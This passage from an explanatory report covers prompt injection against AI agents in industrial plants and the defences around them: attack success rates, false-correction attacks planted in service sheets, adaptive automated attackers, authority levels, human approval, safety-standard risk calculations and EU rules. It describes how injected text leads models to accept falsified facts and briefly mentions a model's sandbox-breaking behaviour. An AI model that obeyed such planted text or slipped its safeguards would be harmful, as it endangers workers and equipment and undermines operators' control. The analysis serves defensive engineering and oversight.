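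The false correction in the service sheet is also the kind of attack that succeeds most often against models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested injections in six industrial document tasks, including writing work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. Across 3,000 trials with five models, 65.1% of the attacks succeeded. In the work-order task, attempts to replace a true fact with a false one succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 27% for attempts to make the model leave something out.

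Three of the five models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a fourth was the old GPT-4o, so the overall rate is a poor guide to current agents. The fifth, a Claude Sonnet model, was much more resistant. It never obeyed a command to ignore its instructions, but it still accepted 45% of the falsifications. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like the legitimate corrections people make every day. They recommend checking facts against several sources, which in the pump case could mean the original manual and the plant's greasing records.

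### How often injection succeeds against current models

In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

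Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, has turned successful attacks from this and later contests into a benchmark. The scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in September. They give the chance that at least one attack succeeds, averaged over the scenarios:

| Model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts |
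|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 27.0% |

The two companies report on slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's general safety filters but without its special injection filters, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. None of the scenarios involved industrial equipment.

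Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it operated a computer by screen and mouse. The attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% in that setting, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tasks with ordinary tools. That is a reason to connect a plant's agent to the historian through an ordinary tool rather than through the operator's screen.

Such scores also go out of date quickly. The Decoder reported a 15-attempt rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on an earlier version of this benchmark. By September the rate was 4.8%, probably because Gray Swan had added hundreds of newer attacks.

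Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against an automated attacker that can adapt to its target, unlike the recorded attacks in a benchmark. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, with 200 attempts at each. The strongest version succeeded in 57% of its attempts and broke 38 of the 40 scenarios at least once. With the injection filters on, it succeeded in 13% of attempts but still broke 36 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions.

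Every successful attack in the unfiltered test was on a request answered by Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety filter flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have been easier to handle, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest. Buyers should still ask which model will answer when a filter redirects a request.

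### Why a low rate can still matter

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63.2% after 1,000. A plant would probably notice a thousand tampered manuals, but an attacker could send one to each of a thousand plants and expect to succeed at about one of them.

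Repeated attempts against the same target are not really independent. VentureBeat cites results for the older Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen without safeguards, where attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 98% after 20. Some situations evidently withstand many attempts while others fail after a few, so a formula that assumes independence tends to overstate the danger to a single target.

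Attacks are becoming easier to attempt. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. But real attackers usually can't see how the agent responds, and each failed attempt gives the plant another chance to detect them.

Many failed attacks are only limited evidence that an agent is secure. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to extract secrets from an assistant that read emails, in which about 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts were independent and typical of what attackers would try, the success rate could be as high as 0.05% (the 95% upper confidence limit, 3 divided by 6,000). Willison still advises against using such a system where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, and an injection could do so in a plant where an agent can change setpoints.

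### Defences and what they cost

Training, warnings in the prompt and filters all depend on a model recognising an attack. They can work well while leaving the agent's abilities largely intact. In Anthropic's browser tests, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. None succeeded when one filter inspected incoming text and another blocked dangerous tool calls. But the attacks had been developed against an older model, and a filter can miss a false greasing interval because it doesn't look dangerous.

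Read-only access, if the database enforces it, prevents the agent from changing data even when the model is completely deceived. However, a person then has to enter every change. The agent can also still give bad advice and, if it can send messages, leak what it reads.

A one-way data link is stricter. Its hardware carries readings out of the plant's control network and has no path back in, so an outsider can't use a prompt or stolen password to send a command through it. The agent can't request a particular reading either, so the plant has to send out copies of everything the agent might need. Engineers have to make any setpoint change themselves. The tampered service sheet would still cause damage, because the maintenance crew would carry out the wrong work order on the pumps.

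Another defence separates the part of the system that reads untrusted text from the part that acts. One model, with no tools, reads the service sheet and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the pump's type and the greasing interval in months. A second model sees only the form. A hidden command can't fit into a field that accepts only a number from 1 to 60, whatever the first model does. The number itself can still be false, so the plant has to compare it with another source. If the form includes a field for free text, the protection again depends partly on the second model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* considers this kind of isolation effective but notes that it makes the system more complex and limits how well an agent can combine information from different places. For example, the form may have no field for a technician's remark that a pump "sounds worse after rain", which might be the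 best clue to a fault.

Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief. If a password works for 15 minutes and only for one pump's records, a thief who finds it in yesterday's log can do nothing with it. The plant needs a service to issue these credentials, and the agent stops working whenever that service fails. Short-lived credentials don't help against injection, because a deceived agent still has valid credentials while it works.

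With an approved tool list, the harness loads only the exact tool versions that someone has reviewed. This blocks a tool whose description or code changes later, but it means every update needs a new review. The list doesn't depend on the model, but it can't detect when an approved document search returns a tampered sheet or a remote server starts returning false data.

It would cost little to give the pump agent read access to the historian and permission only to save drafts, and to have the maintenance system enforce both. A one-way link makes more sense where a wrong command could damage equipment or hurt someone.

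### Finding flaws faster than plants can fix them

AI also helps defenders, especially by finding software flaws before attackers do. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's most capable security model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Some of these may have been in its training data, so its results on new flaws are better evidence of its ability. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says a year of work with successive Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures. Controller makers could search their own software the same way.

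The same skill is useful to attackers. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Researchers are now testing whether attackers could use agents against industrial controllers.

Finding a flaw protects a plant only once somebody installs the fix. Updating a controller often means stopping the machine it runs, and engineers have to test that the new version works with the existing program and doesn't change its timing. The maker of a 20-year-old controller may no longer issue fixes. An extra shutdown can cost more than the risk seems to justify, so a fix may wait until the plant next stops for maintenance. If fixes arrive at random times, the average wait is six months for a plant that stops once a year and two years for one that stops every four years.

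While a plant waits for its next shutdown to install a published fix, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. The plant can reduce the danger by turning off functions it doesn't use and blocking network connections to the affected controller. If an agent uses one of those connections, the plant may have to disconnect the agent until the shutdown.

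## How can an agent's authority be limited?

A plant can set an agent's authority separately for each kind of action, and extend it only when tests support the change. Many agents ask a person to approve their actions, but people approve too readily when requests are frequent or hard to check. Equipment that can hurt someone therefore needs protection that still works if the agent, its checks and the approver are all wrong.

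### Five levels of authority

The table applies five levels to the invented pump, which normally runs at 0.05 cubic metres a second and must stay above 0.04 to protect the heat exchanger.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence the plant should have first |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Fetch flow, head and power | The database account can't write, and the agent picks the right signals and units |
| Recommend | Propose a new flow | Its proposals for past cases at this plant match what later proved right |
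| Act after approval | Change the flow once an operator agrees | Operators reject bad proposals that testers mix in with good ones |
| Act within fixed bounds | Set any flow from 0.045 to 0.055, moving at most 0.002 an hour | Every permitted value is safe in every normal state of the plant, the action check catches planted errors, and the plant can run without the agent |
| Act freely | Set any flow | Far more than the simulations and short trials available in 2026 |

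The level of authority should be set for each action, not for the whole agent. An agent might read the historian freely, save draft work orders and need approval to change the flow. Letting it act freely makes sense in a simulator or on a test rig where nothing valuable can break.

CISA and its partners recommend a similar progression for testing. A plant tests first on equipment built for that purpose, then on realistic systems outside production, which can include real controllers, and only then in production. They also advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, and to set performance and safety thresholds below which ordinary automation or manual control takes over.

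While an agent only recommends changes, its proposals can supply evidence for giving it a higher level of authority. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's changes would force a protective shutdown, a plant needs about 3,000 consecutive proposals that would not have caused one. This is because the upper limit on the shutdown rate after *n* trials without a shutdown is roughly 3/*n*. At ten proposals a day, that takes 300 days. Somebody also has to work out, probably by simulation, what each rejected proposal would have done.

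Such a record covers only the conditions that occurred in those 300 days, and only that version of the agent. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report on agents for software and office work, recommends evaluating a model and its harness as a pair. If the vendor replaces the model after six months, the plant has to decide how much of the record still counts. I would be cautious, since a model that is better on average can still make new mistakes.

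Fixed bounds can be hard to justify. In the *OperAItor* simulations, a valid level setpoint emptied a leaking drum faster, and in Rosenthal's distillation tests an agent drifted away from the specification in small steps that each passed the check. A bound on each value therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the total change. Testing the bounds can also take a long time. Six setpoints with ten permitted values each give a million combinations, and simulating them all at ten seconds apiece would take one computer 116 days for a single starting state of the plant. Narrow bounds on one or two setpoints are much easier to test.

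### What a person approving an action can see

Approval protects a plant only if the person approving can tell a bad proposal from a good one. The best available account of how people oversee agents comes from software. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits before a job, planned it with the agent, occasionally watched it run and reviewed the result. They put most of their effort into planning and review, and most never deliberately followed the agent's reasoning as it worked.

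Some were very thorough. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would later rely on that developer to know how the code worked. But agents produce a lot of code, and each correction can change several places at once, so the reviewer has to start again. The developers coped by taking shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
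- They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to the developer a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, since an agent saves no time if checking its work takes as long as doing it. But how much checking is enough depends on how much harm a mistake could do, and all four shortcuts have dangerous equivalents in a plant. An operator who reads "reduce flow slightly" in the plan may not notice that the command sets the flow to zero. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and had more confidence when they agreed, but two agents that read the same faulty flow meter can agree on a wrong answer.

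The study included only 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave their agents short tasks, which partly explains why they didn't watch them. Plant operators also have a different job from developers. A setpoint change is one number, much easier to read than a thousand lines of code, but its effect depends on the state of the whole plant, and the operator usually can't test it first.

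Operators may get worse at overseeing an agent the longer they work with it. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to run equipment manually and can miss safety information that the AI missed. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensor readings or what they can see and hear.

The other difficulty is that a slow approval can come too late or be based on outdated readings. A failed reflux pump stopped the simulated plant in *OperAItor* after about seven minutes, so an operator who needed ten minutes to investigate would approve the standby pump too late. If an operator approves a lower water flow to a heat exchanger at 2 p.m. based on readings from 1 p.m., the exchanger may need more water by then. The harness should cancel an approval after a set time or when the relevant readings change.

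### Fewer approvals, with better information

Most agent developers nevertheless rely on people to limit an agent's authority. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026, mainly through public documentation. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could reach, such as folders or networks, 15 asked for approval while the agent ran, and 14 accepted written policies. None had a model check every action against the user's original request, a method that several academic papers favour.

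Wang and colleagues argue that better models won't remove the need for people, because a request often leaves out something that only the user knows. This is convincing for preferences, since no model can work out whether a plant would accept lower output this week to save energy unless someone tells it. It is less convincing for physical questions, because a good simulator can predict whether a drum will run dry better than a tired operator can. The wide use of human approval also doesn't show that it works. Codex, one of the 21 systems, can already have a separate model session approve commands, so developers seem willing to move some decisions away from people.

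Wang and colleagues criticize how approval works now. A single coding task can produce dozens of requests, one for each file or command, and users start approving them without reading. Many then choose "always allow", which permanently removes the check. Only two of the 21 systems let users narrow permissions again. A plant would need this option, because an agent's authority should shrink after a model update, a change to the process or a run of bad proposals.

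Asking an operator to approve fewer changes leaves more time to review each one. If an operator has an hour per shift for approvals, sixty requests get one minute each. If fixed rules handle 54 routine changes within tested bounds, the other six get ten minutes each, which is enough time to look at a trend or call somebody in the field. But nobody reviews the 54, so an error in the rules or bounds could go unnoticed for a long time. Reviewing a small sample of them each week would help catch such errors.

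Deciding which requests need a person's approval is the difficult part. Wang and colleagues cite RTBAS, a research system that asks for approval only when an action is risky. In controlled experiments it stopped every targeted attack while making the agent only 2% less useful, but no product had adopted it. Another research system predicts with 85.1% accuracy whether a user would approve a request. That may be accurate enough to sort requests but not to grant them, because about one in seven predictions is wrong and the system also learns to predict approvals that users should have refused.

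In a plant, reversibility is a simple place to start. A change that the operator can undo within minutes may need only fixed bounds, while adding a catalyst or restarting a furnace should always go to a person. The approval screen should then show:

- the present value, the proposed value and the permitted range
- the readings behind the proposal, with their times and at least one from a different instrument
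- the predicted effect, and what will happen if the operator does nothing
- how to reverse the change, if that is possible

As with the greasing intervals in the tampered service sheet, this information should come from the plant's own systems, not from the agent's summary.

A plant can measure how well human approval works by inserting deliberately bad proposals in a simulator. If operators approve 5 out of 20, they catch about 75% of such errors, and any risk calculation should use that figure instead of assuming that they catch everything. The plant can also time the approvals. If operators approve most requests within three seconds, the requests probably serve no purpose.

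### A risk calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes ten setpoint changes a day, and that one in 1,000 would push the plant past a safety limit and force a protective shutdown, or trip. Suppose also that an action check catches 90% of these harmful changes, and that the safety instrumented system fails to act once in every 100 times it is needed.

| Event | Calculation | Number per year |
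|---|---|---|
| Setpoint changes | 10 × 365 | 3,650 |
| Changes that would force a trip | 3,650 × 0.001 | 3.65 |
| Of these, changes that pass the check | 3.65 × 0.1 | 0.365 |
| Harmful events, because the safety system fails too | 0.365 × 0.01 | 0.00365 |

That is one harmful event in about 274 years. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. A company might tolerate ruined equipment at that rate but require fatal explosions to be rarer than once in 10,000 years, in which case the rate is 36 times too high. Making one change a day instead of ten would cut the rate tenfold, and a safety system that failed once in 1,000 times would cut it tenfold again. A company with 100 such units should expect a harmful event about every 2.7 years.

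Trips are expensive even when the safety system works. The Egyptian refinery estimated that an unplanned shutdown costs $35 million. At that price, 0.365 trips a year would cost an average of $12.8 million a year, which could easily exceed what the agent saves. The action check may therefore be worth more for preventing trips than for preventing accidents.

The 90% catch rate also needs evidence. If testers plant 50 bad changes and the check catches 45, the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. At 78%, the agent would cause 0.80 trips a year instead of 0.365. IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a protective function in the ordinary control system. A check that runs there could therefore get no credit for catching more than 90% of bad changes, however well it did in tests.

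### Why one demand a year matters

A demand is an occasion on which a safety system has to act. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, a system is in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year and in high-demand mode if they come more often. Engineers measure how likely a low-demand system is to fail when needed, and the hourly rate at which a high-demand system develops dangerous faults.

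The agent causes 0.365 demands a year with the check and 3.65 without it. The check therefore determines whether the system is in low-demand or high-demand mode, unless the plant has other causes of trips. If those already produce 0.7 demands a year, the agent brings the total to 1.065 even with the check, which puts the system in high-demand mode. Engineers who designed it for rare demands would have to reassess it.

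The measure changes because simple multiplication stops working. Suppose a safety system develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 a year and engineers test it once a year. A fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the system is unavailable 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of the time, which gives a figure like "once in 100 demands". But at 3.65 demands a year, multiplication gives 3.65 × 0.01 = 0.0365 harmful events a year, more than the 0.02 faults a year that could cause them.

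A better formula counts the faults that meet a demand before the next test finds them. If λ is the rate of hidden faults, *D* the number of demands a year and *T* the years between tests, and demands come at random times, then

harmful events per year = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−*DT*)) / (*DT*)]

This gives 0.0147 without the check and 0.0032 with it. The low-demand figure is close to the 0.00365 from multiplication, as it should be. But the check now reduces harmful events by a factor of 4.5, less than the factor of ten expected from its 90% catch rate.

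### When the agent and its checks share a sensor

All these calculations assume that the agent, the check and the safety system fail independently. But a single faulty sensor, like the pressure sensor that read too low in *OperAItor*, can make the agent and the check fail together.

Suppose a shared sensor causes 20% of the 3.65 dangerous changes, or 0.73 a year. The check misses all of these and catches 90% of the other 2.92. The number of trips is then

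0.73 + 2.92 × 0.1 = 1.022 a year

This is nearly three times the original estimate, and enough on its own to put the safety system in high-demand mode.

The risk is much higher if the safety system also uses that sensor. Nothing then stops the dangerous changes that the sensor causes, and the plant has about 0.73 harmful events a year, 200 times the original estimate. Even if the shared sensor caused only 1% of the dangerous changes, there would be 0.040 harmful events a year, 11 times the estimate. For this plant, a separate sensor for the safety system would prevent far more harm than a better action check.

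Layers can share more than sensors. An engineer might copy the same wrong limit into the agent's instructions and the check, or one network failure might stop both. The next edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements on such common-cause failures to its part on hardware, according to the IEC listing. A useful check on a sensor compares it with one that relies on different physics. In a distillation column, for example, the boiling temperature rises with pressure, so a thermometer can help expose a pressure sensor that has drifted.

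### What the safety standards cover

As of early December 2026, the current editions of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 both predate language-model agents. The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November, but the IEC listing still shows it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. IEC 61511 dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017, according to the IEC (2026) catalogue.

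The third edition of IEC 61508 will deal with AI mainly by defining which kinds it covers. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* divides AI software into three technology classes. Broadly, existing safety methods are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified an adequate set of methods for class III. The draft applies to class I, applies to class II in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and excludes class III.

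A large language model probably belongs in class III, because its developers can't specify its behaviour in advance or test more than a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. If so, a plant couldn't use the new edition to justify a language model as part of a safety function. This fits the view of CISA and its partners that such models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions. That restriction wouldn't prevent a plant from using an agent for ordinary control while a conventional safety system protects the plant.

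ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers that arrangement and two others, AI inside a safety function and AI used to design one. It is a technical report, so it offers methods and warnings but sets no requirements. TS 22440 is supposed to set them but is unfinished. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, lists its part with the requirements as a project. Its part with worked examples was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

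The principles that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 are currently the most specific official guidance for agents in a plant. They are voluntary, and they acknowledge that most international AI standards were written with office systems in mind and that AI may not meet the certification requirements for critical infrastructure.

### The European Union's rules and dates

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including some systems in critical infrastructure and industrial products. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those requirements because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. The main dates for industry are now:

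| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Most other parts of the AI Act | 2 August 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation, replacing an older directive | 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Matching AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

Machinery has its own row because the 2026 changes removed an overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the maker of an AI-enabled machine could have faced separate requirements under both. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements with the same level of protection to the Machinery Regulation.

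Whether an industrial agent is high-risk will often depend on whether it counts as a "safety component". Under the 2026 regulation, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Optimising performance, assisting users and automating work don't count. An agent that adjusts a pump to save energy would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, but one that decides when to shut the pump down to protect people would meet it.

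The law firm Cooley reads the high-risk rules as exempting an optimising function only if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. On that reading, an agent that saves energy by changing a reactor's temperature could fall under the rules, even though nobody intended it to protect anyone. Its maker would be unwise to assume that marketing it as an optimisation tool exempts it.

Products already on sale get a grace period. If a company lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. This works well for a machine that stays the same for ten years. It is harder to tell how the grace period applies to agents, because a vendor may replace the model inside one several times a year, and the regulation's explanation of the grace period doesn't mention such replacements.

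### Who answers for an agent's act

An agent can't be sued or dismissed, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. CISA and its partners write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They advise operators to agree on roles in advance with the AI's developer, the equipment supplier and the integrator (the company that connects the agent to the plant).

Suppose the pump agent sets the flow to 0.03 cubic metres a second, below the minimum of 0.04, and the heat exchanger overheats. If the plant operator's staff widened the agent's bounds to stop the approval requests, responsibility naturally falls on the operator. If the integrator entered the limit in the wrong unit, it made an ordinary engineering mistake. The model's developer bears more responsibility if it knew that a new version misread such limits and told nobody. All three may share responsibility for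 a single accident, and their contracts will affect who finally pays.

Operators usually can't hand over all of their responsibility. They decide whether to run the plant, which actions to allow and whether the safety system works, and employers are generally required by law to keep their workplaces safe. Model developers are further removed from the plant and may not know that anyone has connected their model to a pump. But operators can't inspect most models, so it would be unfair to expect them to find faults that only the developer can see.

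The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A worker injured by a defective agent could claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so a plant's owner would have to rely on its contracts to recover the cost of a ruined heat exchanger.

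Contracts can also make the facts easier to establish. CISA and its partners suggest requiring vendors to disclose where their products contain AI, to report any sign that it can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and to let the operator switch the AI off. An operator could also require advance notice of every model change. The plant should also log the agent's actions under its own identity. If the agent shares an engineer's account, any change it makes to a pump's setpoint will be logged as the engineer's.
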